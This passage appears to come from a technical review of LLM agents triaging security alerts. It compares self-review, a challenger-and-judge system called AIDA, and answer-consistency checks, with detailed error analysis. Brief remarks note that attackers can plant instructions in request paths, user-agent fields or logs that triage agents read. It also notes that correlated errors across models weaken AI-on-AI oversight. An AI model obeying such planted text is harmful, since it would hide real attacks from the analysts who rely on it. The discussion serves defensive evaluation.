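Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best and cost the least. It used 5,075 tokens per alert (tokens are the pieces of text providers charge for), compared with 28,002 for Self-Consistency and 33,438 for Chain-of-Verification. The cost per alert ranged from about $0.016 to $0.107. For a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, the most expensive approach would cost about $1,070 a day instead of $160, and it would miss more attacks.

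Majority voting helps only if the agent is usually right about the alert in question. If the agent escalates a particular attack in 40% of independent runs, at least two of three runs will escalate it only 35% of the time. Voting also reduces occasional false alarms, since a benign alert that the agent escalates in 10% of runs will get at least two votes only about 3% of the time. The results fit this pattern, as voting had 12 fewer false alarms and 6 more missed attacks than a single ReAct run. A team could instead treat a split vote as a reason to abstain.

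The approaches often missed different attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, all five approaches caught 32 and all five missed 26, so at least one approach caught 199. Escalating an alert whenever any approach did so would cut the miss rate to 11.6%. It would also require running all five investigations, escalate 143 benign alerts, and send 27% of all alerts to analysts. Its F1 would be about 0.70, below Direct-Prompt's.

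### What the reviews changed

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both reached a first decision and then reviewed it, so readers can separate the effect of the review from the effect of the investigation.

| | Self-Refine, before → after | Chain-of-Verification, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated | 116 → 110 | 121 → 67 |
| Benign alerts escalated | 8 → 65 | 16 → 69 |
| F1 | 0.665 → 0.550 | 0.669 → 0.371 |
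| Wrong decisions repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 79 | 132 |
| Net correction | −63 | −107 |

Of the 95 changes Self-Refine made, 73 turned a dismissal into an escalation. Most of the newly escalated alerts were benign, and the review also dismissed some attacks that the agent had already caught. Despite the added escalations, the agent caught six fewer attacks after the review than before it.

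Chain-of-Verification changed 157 decisions. Tsegai and colleagues emphasise the 79 escalations that it turned into dismissals, which nearly halved the number of attacks caught. The other 78 changes turned dismissals into escalations and added many false alarms. The number of alerts sent to analysts therefore barely changed, from 137 to 136, but the share that were attacks fell from 88% to 49%. A manager who tracked only the number of alerts sent to analysts would have missed this decline. After the review, 1,020 of the 1,247 decisions were right, two fewer than if the agent had dismissed every alert.

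The reviews had some ability to recognise errors, since they changed wrong decisions at a higher rate than right ones. Before its review, Self-Refine had 117 wrong decisions and 1,130 right ones. The review changed 14% of the wrong decisions and 7% of the right ones. Because there were nearly ten times as many right decisions, it still changed more right decisions than wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification changed 21% of the wrong decisions and 12% of the right ones.

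This is the same base-rate problem that makes a check better at flagging verdicts than at overruling them. At these rates, either review would correct as many verdicts as it made wrong only if the agent erred on about a third of alerts, but here it erred on fewer than one in ten. If Self-Refine had flagged the 95 decisions instead of changing them, an analyst would have read about six alerts for each error found. That may be worth doing, but it would have missed 101 of the original 117 errors.

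### Why a second look can make things worse

In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model retrieved no new records during the review and changed its decision by reading the same logs differently. At least 58 of the 79 spoiled decisions must have come from these changes, because only 21 changes followed a new record. Many alerts fit both a benign and a malicious explanation, and a request for criticism encourages the model to argue for whichever one it didn't choose, without giving it any new evidence.

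Self-review does work on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models that revised their answers without tools or outside feedback. Review improved the models' average results on every benchmark. The largest gains were on satisfiability puzzles, where the task is to find true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. A solution can be hard to find but is easy to verify, because the model can check whether each part of the formula holds. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on these puzzles rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it did not change any right answers to wrong ones.

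On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model's review changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. The model also did worse after review in a word-association game, where it changed its first clue in about 99% of turns. A verdict on an alert is closer to these tasks than to the puzzles, because the agent can check whether there were 286 failed logins, but no formula shows whether they amount to an attack.

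Stronger models may do less damage when they review their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview changed 2.93% of its answers from right to wrong and 4.00% from wrong to right. It had little room to improve, though, since 84% of its first answers were already right.

#### A fresh context

A model may miss its own mistakes partly because of where they appear. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They then repeated the same claim as if it had come from a user, a tool or a stored memory. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B openly rejected the claim in none of 30 cases when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 26 of 30 when it also appeared as a memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53% to 93%. For two smaller models trained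 to reason at length, most of the changes were too small to rule out chance.

This made the models point out more errors but didn't make their final answers more accurate. Often they had already worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. An analyst reading the agent's reasoning would benefit from having the error pointed out, even if the verdict stayed the same.

A team can also give the review to a new session that contains only the finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The new session found 27% of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28%. The new session raised fewer mistaken objections, but its overall advantage (an F1 of 28.6% against 27.1%) could easily be chance. It clearly beat a second review in the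 original session, which had an F1 of 21.7%. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the errors. This was a small test by one author, who later excluded one run because its records could not be verified.

Tsegai and colleagues classed Chain-of-Verification as review within the same context, so their result on alerts doesn't show how the factored version, which hides the draft from the model, would perform in triage.

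#### New evidence

The evidence that new information helps a model correct itself is stronger than the evidence that a new context does. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes got worse. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found that self-correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, but found no successful case in general tasks where the feedback came from a prompted model alone. The newer results from Stav and colleagues weaken the case against self-correction without outside feedback when answers are easy to check.

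However, the maths gain reported by Madaan and colleagues depended on outside feedback on whether the answer was wrong, which a SOC doesn't have while an alert is open. The SOC can instead check more logs, lists of machines and their purposes, and records of planned changes. For example, a reviewer who suspects that a scheduled job caused daryl's failed logins can look for the job. Finding it would support the benign explanation, but an empty search would leave the question open.

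The triage study doesn't show how much this would help, because Tsegai and colleagues don't give separate results for the 21 Self-Refine changes that followed a new record. They responded to the failures by building AIDA, a system with a separate challenger and judge that can order more searches.

### Dismissals after empty searches

The same study measured how much more often agents dismissed attacks when none of their searches returned a record.

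| Approach | Attacks dismissed when no search returned records | Attacks dismissed when at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |

For ReAct, these percentages correspond to 69 of 70 attack alerts without records and 47 of 155 with them. ReAct also dismissed attacks more often as empty results accumulated. It escalated 86.5% of attacks when none of its searches came back empty, but 11.9% after two empty results.

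The empty results may have caused the dismissals, since *Search Engines Never Say No* cites earlier work in which agents treated empty tool results as data. But the agents that made these dismissals chose their own searches, so other things could explain the pattern. An attack that leaves a single log line gives a search little to find and is also harder to recognise. An agent that already leans towards dismissal may choose its search terms less carefully.

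Tsegai and colleagues used benign alerts as a comparison and found that whether the agents had records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents dismissed at least 93% of benign alerts either way, so the rate had little room to rise. A better test would give the agent the same alert and the same searches twice, once with the records and once with an empty result in their place.

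Even if empty results are the cause, dealing with them would prevent only some of the missed attacks. Of the 602 attacks missed across the five approaches, 211 followed an investigation that returned no records. In the other 391, the agent found records and still dismissed the alert. Refusing every dismissal without records would also escalate many benign alerts, because 937 correct dismissals had no records either. On average, each approach would escalate about 230 more of the 1,247 alerts, including about 42 attacks it had missed. Requiring another search first, or a benign explanation drawn from the alert itself, might avoid some of the unnecessary escalations.

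None of the approaches consistently searched more before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. Depending on the approach, the average number of tool calls before a dismissal ranged from 14% fewer to 25% more than before an escalation. Four of the five approaches made fewer successful searches before a dismissal, even though an analyst is less likely to review a dismissal than an escalation. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

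### Two rules would nearly solve the benchmark

Two detection rules produced nearly all the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH's sample. One fires when a web server returns a 400 error because it can't process a request, and the other fires when the same source causes several such errors.

| Detection rule | Attack alerts | Benign alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server 400 error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated 400 errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
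| All other rules | 5 | 1,022 |

Someone who escalated every alert from these two rules and dismissed the rest would catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts with no false alarms:

F1 = (2 × 220) ÷ (220 + 225) ≈ 0.989

That is far above the 0.744 of the best of the five approaches, and also above AIDA's 0.958. But the calculation used the labels. Nobody could have known beforehand that these two rules would contain only attacks, so it isn't fair to compare the result with that of an agent that never saw the labels.

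The test covers a narrow range of attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from attempts to guess the names of directories on a web server, and 94 came from scans for weaknesses in WordPress, a common system for running websites. Only three came from scanning for other services and two from an attempt to gain higher privileges. The miss rates therefore apply almost entirely to web scanning and give very little information about stolen passwords or an intruder who moves between machines. Many of the alerts also record the same scan, so they are not independent examples, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published confidence intervals suggest.

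At another organisation, 400 errors might come mostly from broken links or badly written software. An agent that had learned to escalate them would score well on ALERT-BENCH but flood those analysts with false alarms. The labels are also open to disagreement. They record whether an alert belonged to the staged attack, but public web servers are scanned all the time, and some teams would choose to dismiss a scan that found nothing. Part of the miss rate may therefore reflect a different view of what deserves an analyst's attention. In three cases, the log line behind an attack alert differed from one labelled benign only in its timestamp and process number.

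Attacks are also unusually common in the sample, at 18% of alerts. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) describes the public alert data for the same staged attack. About 33% of the Wazuh alerts in that data were attack-related, compared with only 44 of the 9,186 alerts from Suricata, a network intrusion detector. When attacks are rarer, false alarms take up more of an analyst's time. If one alert in 1,000 were an attack and Self-Refine kept the error rates it had here, about one escalated alert in 16 would be an attack before its review, and about one in 130 after it.

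The same paper found only one existing alert dataset that met its requirements, and ALERT-BENCH uses that dataset's labelling method. There is little other public material for repeating the comparison.

The choice of model also limits the results, because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that required searches through 57 tables of security logs. With partial credit for intermediate findings, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.338 out of 1 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606. A newer model would probably miss fewer of the attacks in ALERT-BENCH, and it might also reverse fewer of its own correct decisions.

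The before-and-after comparison is more reliable than the miss rates because each review started from a decision the same model had just made about the same alert. But the alerts were mostly web scans, ordinary mail logins and routine network traffic, and an agent might reconsider a less familiar kind of attack differently.

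## A separate challenger and judge

After self-review failed, Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA, which uses separate agents for the review. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a challenger looks for faults in it, and a judge decides. On the 1,247 ALERT-BENCH alerts, again using GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts, while the best of the five earlier approaches missed 40.4%. The investigating agent found all of the extra attacks itself, and the challenger and judge only removed false alarms.

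### How AIDA divides the work

For each alert, the agents share a ledger that they can add to but not edit. Three of the four roles are calls to a language model with different instructions, and the fourth, the Executor, is ordinary code.

| Role | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist | The alert, the evidence so far and any request from the Judge | Search requests, then a thesis: a proposed verdict that cites ledger entries, with a confidence from 0 to 1 |
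| Executor | One search request | A result marked as records found, empty or failed |
| Adversary | The alert, the thesis and the evidence, without the Strategist's reasoning | A challenge, with a strength from 0 to 1 |
| Judge | The thesis, the challenge and the evidence | A verdict, or a request for specific further evidence |

The Strategist can make up to five searches in a round. If it hasn't committed to a thesis by then, it must do so in its next output, based on what it has found. The Executor checks each request, retries temporary failures, and marks failed queries so they aren't mistaken for empty results.

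The Adversary first checks that the facts in the thesis appear in the ledger. It can then cite evidence that contradicts the verdict, or name missing evidence that could change it, but it can't search for that evidence itself. The Judge either decides or orders another round, in which the Strategist gets five more searches. The Judge has to decide in the third round. AIDA has no "uncertain" verdict, so even a doubtful alert is escalated or dismissed.

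### A mail login, escalated and then dismissed

Tsegai and colleagues illustrate the process with a low-severity alert about a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven successful logins in three minutes for one user, rebecca.blake, all from the same internal address. It concluded that the logins were too close together for a person and proposed, with a confidence of 0.95, that this was an attack. It also cited the alert's label, "Valid Accounts", which refers to a technique in which an intruder uses a genuine account.

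The Adversary objected with a strength of 0.85. There were no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The "Valid Accounts" label applies to every successful login, so it wasn't evidence of an attack. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert. Nobody had run a new search, so the correction came entirely from interpreting the same records differently.

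An intruder who stole rebecca's password and worked from an infected machine inside the network could leave the same seven records. The benchmark can't show whether AIDA would catch that. All 433 alerts from this login rule were benign, so an agent that dismissed them all without looking would have been right every time.

### More evidence to dismiss than to escalate

A missed attack usually costs much more than a false alarm, so a team should escalate some alerts that are probably benign. If p is the probability that an alert comes from an attack, escalation is the cheaper choice when

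p × cost of a missed attack > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a missed attack does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the team should escalate whenever the probability p of a real attack is above 1/51, or about 2%.

AIDA applies this idea through written instructions, without calculating a threshold. Under those instructions, a missed attack is substantially worse than a false alarm. The Judge can escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss one, it needs a benign explanation or no sign of an attack in the alert itself. According to the paper, the Judge can also dismiss an alert after a sufficiently complete investigation, which was one of its grounds for dismissing the mail login.

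These rules sometimes conflict with the cost calculation. An alert with a 10% chance of being an attack and no concrete evidence behind it would fail the test for escalation, although escalating it would be cheaper on average. The rule about the alert's content can also miss an intruder with a stolen password, who may do nothing that looks unusual in a single alert.

AIDA searched more before dismissing than before escalating, averaging 4.79 tool calls before a dismissal and 2.27 before an escalation. Counting only searches that returned records, the averages were 2.78 and 1.93. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never ordered a second round, so all the extra searching came from the Strategist, whose instructions describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision.

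### What the review changed

The Judge changed 31 of the 1,247 verdicts. In all 31, the Strategist had classified a benign alert as an attack, and the Judge correctly dismissed the alert. Undoing those changes gives the result AIDA would have had without a review.

| | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) | F1 | Investigation load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt, the best earlier approach | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 0.744 | 10.8% |
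| AIDA before review | 7 (3.1%) | 43 | 0.897 | 20.9% |
| AIDA after review | 7 (3.1%) | 12 | 0.958 | 18.4% |

This comparison isolates the effect of the review fairly well. Every investigation ended in the first round, so the Strategist had fixed its verdict before the Adversary or the Judge acted. About 70% of the improvement in F1 over Direct-Prompt and the entire reduction in missed attacks were present before the review.

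Removing false alarms is still valuable, especially where attacks are rare. If one alert in 1,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, the review would raise the share of escalated alerts that are attacks from about one in 44 to about one in 13. The net correction of +31 is also far better than the −63 and −107 of the two forms of self-review.

The Adversary's challenge had a strength of at least 0.8 in the 31 cases the Judge overturned and at most 0.2 in all the others. The seven missed attacks and 12 false alarms that remained after the review were all among the weakly challenged cases, so an analyst who read only the strongly challenged ones would have found none of these 19 errors.

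AIDA missed three of the 220 alerts from web scanning and four of the five from other kinds of attack. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but they are a reason not to assume the 3.1% miss rate applies to other attacks. Three of the seven missed alerts were the ones whose log lines are nearly identical to benign ones, so reading those lines more carefully wouldn't have helped.

### Why the first verdict improved

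ReAct missed 116 attacks and the Strategist missed seven, although both used the same model and searches and had a limit of five calls. One difference is how often their searches returned nothing. The five earlier approaches each had at least one empty search in 97 to 208 of the 225 attack investigations, while AIDA had at least one in only ten investigations. AIDA missed four of those ten attacks and three of the other 215.

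Part of this may come from stopping sooner. An agent that recognises an attack from the alert itself makes fewer searches, so it has fewer chances to get an empty result. The Strategist's instructions encourage this with a note that the alert's content may be the only sign of an attack in scanning and other single-step events. They tell the agent to prefer escalation when that content shows traces of an attack tool, and to try other search terms and time windows when a search finds little.

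That advice suits ALERT-BENCH well, since nearly all of its attack alerts came from web scanning. Tsegai and colleagues tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recorded attack. None of those alerts were in the test, but the researchers had seen what kind of alerts to expect. They report no similar tuning for the five rivals. Some of the gap between 0.744 and 0.958 may therefore come from better-fitted instructions rather than the division into roles. A fairer comparison would give ReAct the Strategist's instructions and tune both systems on the same 170 alerts.

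The instructions also tell the agents to look at request paths and the text that software uses to identify itself. An attacker can plant instructions in either field.

### Removing one role at a time

Tsegai and colleagues tested versions of AIDA with roles removed on 300 of the alerts, 54 of which were attacks. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Version | Who decides | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
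|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | Strategist | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Without the Judge | Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Without the Adversary | Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All roles | Judge | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Only the difference between the full system and the version without the Judge was statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.131 for the gain in F1. In the version without the Judge, the Adversary made the final decision, so the result shows that the agent looking for faults shouldn't also decide. The interval for the full system's gain over the Strategist alone includes zero (−0.004 to 0.093), so the results don't show that a Judge improves on the Strategist alone.

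The Adversary's contribution is even less clear. Adding it to the Strategist and Judge more than doubled token use and raised F1 by 0.006, a difference well within chance. The version without it missed two fewer attacks, which could also be chance. On the larger sample, the review corrected 31 decisions and spoiled none, which is hard to attribute to chance. The review as a whole therefore probably reduces false alarms, but it is unclear which part of it is responsible.

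A simple threshold might replace the Judge. On the 1,247 alerts, reversing the Strategist's thesis whenever the strength of the Adversary's challenge exceeded 0.5 would have given the same verdicts as the Judge. This rule would save every call to the Judge, but it comes from looking at the results afterwards, so it would need a test on new alerts.

Giving the Adversary the last word probably raised false alarms because a reviewer asked to find faults tends to find too many. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a study outside security, found that models reviewing their own work rejected 35% of their correct answers. This did little damage because the model left its answer unchanged after 15 of 18 mistaken rejections. A reviewer from a different model family needed 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, versus 6.6 for self-review. AIDA's main test used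 GPT-4.1 in all three model roles, so it can't show whether an Adversary from another family would do better.

On the main sample, AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.109 per alert, or $1,090 a day for 10,000 alerts. Going by token counts, the Strategist alone would cost about $220 of that. The other $870 would go to the review, which would remove roughly 250 false alarms a day at about $3.50 each. An analyst paid $50 an hour earns $3.50 in about four minutes, so the review could pay for itself if closing a false alarm takes longer than that.

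### Specialists and occasional challengers

*CORTEX* also splits triage among several agents, but none of them argues against the verdict. One agent matches the alert to one or more workflows, such as those for new users or for PowerShell, a command tool on Windows. For each workflow, another agent runs the lookups and the system applies a written rule. The last agent combines the results and escalates the alert if any workflow's result is to escalate. This is another way to make alerts harder to dismiss than to escalate, since every workflow has to support a dismissal.

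On investigations recorded in working SOCs, CORTEX had an F1 of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. CORTEX used 23,600 tokens and took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single agent used 4,152 tokens and took 45 seconds. The paper has no separate tests of the roles, so the improvement could come from the division of work or from the written rules.

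It also reports that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but it defines that rate using wrong "non-actionable" predictions. When the system wrongly calls an alert non-actionable, it has normally missed an attack, so it isn't clear which error the figure measures. The paper gives no separate rate for missed attacks.

It helps to escalate an alert when any workflow does, but only if each workflow handles missing evidence well. CORTEX's rule for new users escalates if the user has administrator rights, but when the lookup finds no record of the user, the rule marks those rights "Unknown" and dismisses the alert. The rule for changes to login methods instead escalates when it can't find the user. The PowerShell rule escalates malicious code only if an administrator ran it, so CORTEX dismisses malicious code run by an ordinary employee if no other workflow applies.

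*WARDEN*, a master's thesis by Zane, describes a challenger that runs only on severe or uncertain cases. In a working SOC, analysts chose 60 alerts for the system, and the challenger reviewed 35 of them. It changed the confidence score in four cases and the verdict in none, and added about two minutes per alert. But it did point out missing evidence, which the investigating agent then looked up, and it corrected some attack technique labels.

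WARDEN's challenger receives the full record of the investigation, whereas AIDA's Adversary doesn't see the Strategist's reasoning. That could explain why the Adversary overturned verdicts and the challenger didn't. But the two systems also handled different alerts, and WARDEN could mark an alert for human review, as it did for 32 of its 60. Those 60 alerts had no independent labels, so it's unclear whether the unchanged verdicts were right or the challenger missed the same errors as the investigator.

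### Other models and a second attack

AIDA's results depend heavily on the model. Tsegai and colleagues ran it on the same 300 alerts with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 | 0.952 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 | 0.777 |
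| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 | 0.098 |

Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 and beat much larger models. Gemma4 31B missed no attacks, and some teams might prefer it despite its 31 false alarms. Extra rounds of investigation helped only some models. GPT-OSS 120B corrected seven wrong verdicts and reversed no correct ones, while Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 but reversed 33 that had been correct. A team therefore can't assume that AIDA's error rates will hold for the model it uses.

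The second test used another recorded attack from the same collection, with the same instructions. The attacker scanned for weaknesses, uploaded a program for controlling the web server, cracked passwords, ran commands remotely and stole data. Of 337 alerts, 20 were attack-related. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927. The Strategist called an ordinary mail login an attack in seven cases, and the Judge reversed all seven.

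Because there were only 20 attack alerts, the 95% interval for the share AIDA caught is about 76% to 99%. The paper doesn't break these alerts down by attack stage, so AIDA's catch rate for password cracking or data theft is unknown.

The missed alert came from a sweep in which the attacker requested one web address after another to find hidden directories. The Strategist searched only for the address in the alert. The attacker had requested it once, so the search returned nothing except the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge saw only that record and agreed to dismiss the alert. Searching for everything the attacker had requested in those few minutes would probably have exposed the sweep, and the Adversary could have asked for that search but didn't.

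### Shared blind spots

Two checks that each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. For two checks with the same miss rate m, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. With m at 20% and r at 0.5, both checks miss 12% of errors.

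In the directory sweep, the agents shared incomplete evidence, so a different model in the Judge's role might have made the same mistake. Agents can also share errors because their models have similar weaknesses. AIDA's results include a small test of whether changing the model helps. On the 300 alerts, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B each missed four attacks and raised one false alarm, and their verdicts differed on only two alerts. They therefore shared four of their five errors, including at least three missed attacks. Escalating every alert that either model escalated would have caught at most one more attack than using one model alone. The shared errors may come partly from the shared instructions, or from attacks whose records look exactly like benign ones.

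Studies outside security also find that models make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. Missed attacks may not be as correlated as forecasting errors, but if they were, two checks that each miss 20% of attacks would miss the same attack about 16% of the time. At a correlation of 0.2, this would happen about 7% of the time.

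Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. That figure doesn't transfer to triage, where there are only two verdicts, so two wrong models always agree. A more relevant result is that using one model's answers to grade the others inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct.

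More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Upgrading both the investigator and its reviewer could therefore reduce errors while making the reviewer less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

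### Agents that give way to each other

A reviewer can also start with the right answer and abandon it when another agent disagrees. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) describes agents giving up correct judgments to follow a majority. Tsegai and colleagues cite the paper when explaining the risks of shared context.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured conformity in 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone and then saw what other models had supposedly answered. On general-knowledge questions, one wrong answer from another model made them abandon 11.2% of their correct answers, and a unanimous wrong group made them abandon 22.8%. On questions that required recalling a specific fact, the figures were 42.5% and 71.0%. Adding a short reason to the group's answer made it slightly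 more persuasive, while expressing certainty made it less persuasive.

Telling a model to stand by its answers also makes it worse at accepting corrections. With the strongest published method, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on the general-knowledge questions but accepted 15.3 points fewer correct answers from others. A judge has to keep a correct thesis and also accept a correct challenge. Reasoning through the question before answering improved both rates, but only in subjects where the models could usually work out the answer for themselves.

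AIDA's Judge is similarly told to form its own view of the search results before weighing the arguments, but its prompt already contains the thesis and the challenge. A team could instead have the Judge record a first verdict from the evidence alone, then give it the arguments. Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that this would help less when the evidence doesn't settle the question, as with a single record from a directory sweep.

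How a prompt identifies other agents can also affect a model's answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group label, 16.7% when they were labeled as part of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labeled as part of another group. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the rate without labels to 6.7% and removed most of the labels' effect. A judge doesn't need to know which model or vendor wrote an argument, so a team can leave that out of the prompt.

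## Acting only when repeated answers agree

A team can ask one model the same question several times and let the agent act only if the answers agree. If they differ, the agent abstains and seeks more evidence or a human decision. This catches errors that vary between attempts but misses errors that the model repeats. In tests of an incident-response planner, 2% of actions were hallucinated when the planner could abstain, compared with 6% when it couldn't. The planner also received feedback each time it abstained, which may explain part of the difference.

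### Measuring disagreement

A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Most attempts should reach the same answer if the model has good grounds for it, whereas guesses tend to vary. Comparing the exact wording would exaggerate the disagreement, because "someone guessed daryl's password" and "daryl's password was guessed" are the same answer.

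Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement in meaning instead. Their method samples several answers, usually ten, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, p_k is the share of answers in group k, and the semantic entropy is

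H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose a model explains daryl's failed logins ten times. It attributes them to a scheduled job seven times, an outsider twice and a broken web application once. The entropy of these answers is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if they all differed. The agent abstains when the entropy exceeds a threshold the team has chosen.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For entropy based on exact wording, the figure was 69%.

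The grouping step can make mistakes. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and reported disagreement. In a SOC, one answer might give the address 10.0.0.5 and another "the finance laptop", and only a list of the organisation's machines would show that both refer to the same computer.

### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors. Farquhar and colleagues note that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these cases separately in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeated the model's wrong answer.

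In tests on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 82–92% of the time when errors varied across samples. When a model repeated the same wrong answer (a self-consistent error), this fell to 36–54%, which is no better than chance. This is almost true by definition, because identical answers have zero entropy and no right answer can score lower. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so sampling may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

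A different model can help with these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This overlap is much smaller than the one described in the previous section, partly because it counts only cases where the other model gives the same wrong answer every time.

A model can also repeat an error because the error is already in its prompt. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy in long answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. Three recommendations may agree because they all rely on the same invented login in an agent's summary. Each attempt should start from the raw records.

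Requiring repeated answers to agree doesn't help if every attempt runs the same poor search. Tsegai and colleagues found that ReAct had a 98.6% dismissal rate when no search returned a record. At that rate, three independent runs would all dismiss an attack about 96% of the time. An attacker can also produce agreement by planting text in the logs, because every attempt reads it.

### Agreement between whole investigations

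An agent can repeat its entire investigation, choosing its searches anew each time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The table compares a single run with a rule that answers only when three runs agree.

| Model | Right in a single run | Questions answered when three runs must agree | Right among those answers |
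|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 61.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 55.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% |

On 1,000 such questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get about 185 wrong in single runs. Under the rule, it would answer 618 and get about 75 of those wrong. It would withhold the other 382 answers, about 272 of which would have been right. In a SOC, the withheld answers would be extra alerts for analysts. Gemini 3 Pro withheld over a third of its answers but gained almost no accuracy.

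Taking the majority answer of three runs, without abstaining, added at most two percentage points. Majority voting also did little for triage. Mehta attributes the small gain to early wrong steps, which send an agent down the same wrong path each time. About 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where its runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% of Llama's. Claude was the more consistent agent, so disagreement between its runs gave less warning of mistakes. Some of these errors were only differences in wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

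Disagreement between runs was still a better warning of a wrong answer than the agent's own confidence rating. For the three models Mehta compared, disagreement ranked wrong answers as more suspect than right ones 65–74% of the time, compared with 48–55% for the confidence ratings.

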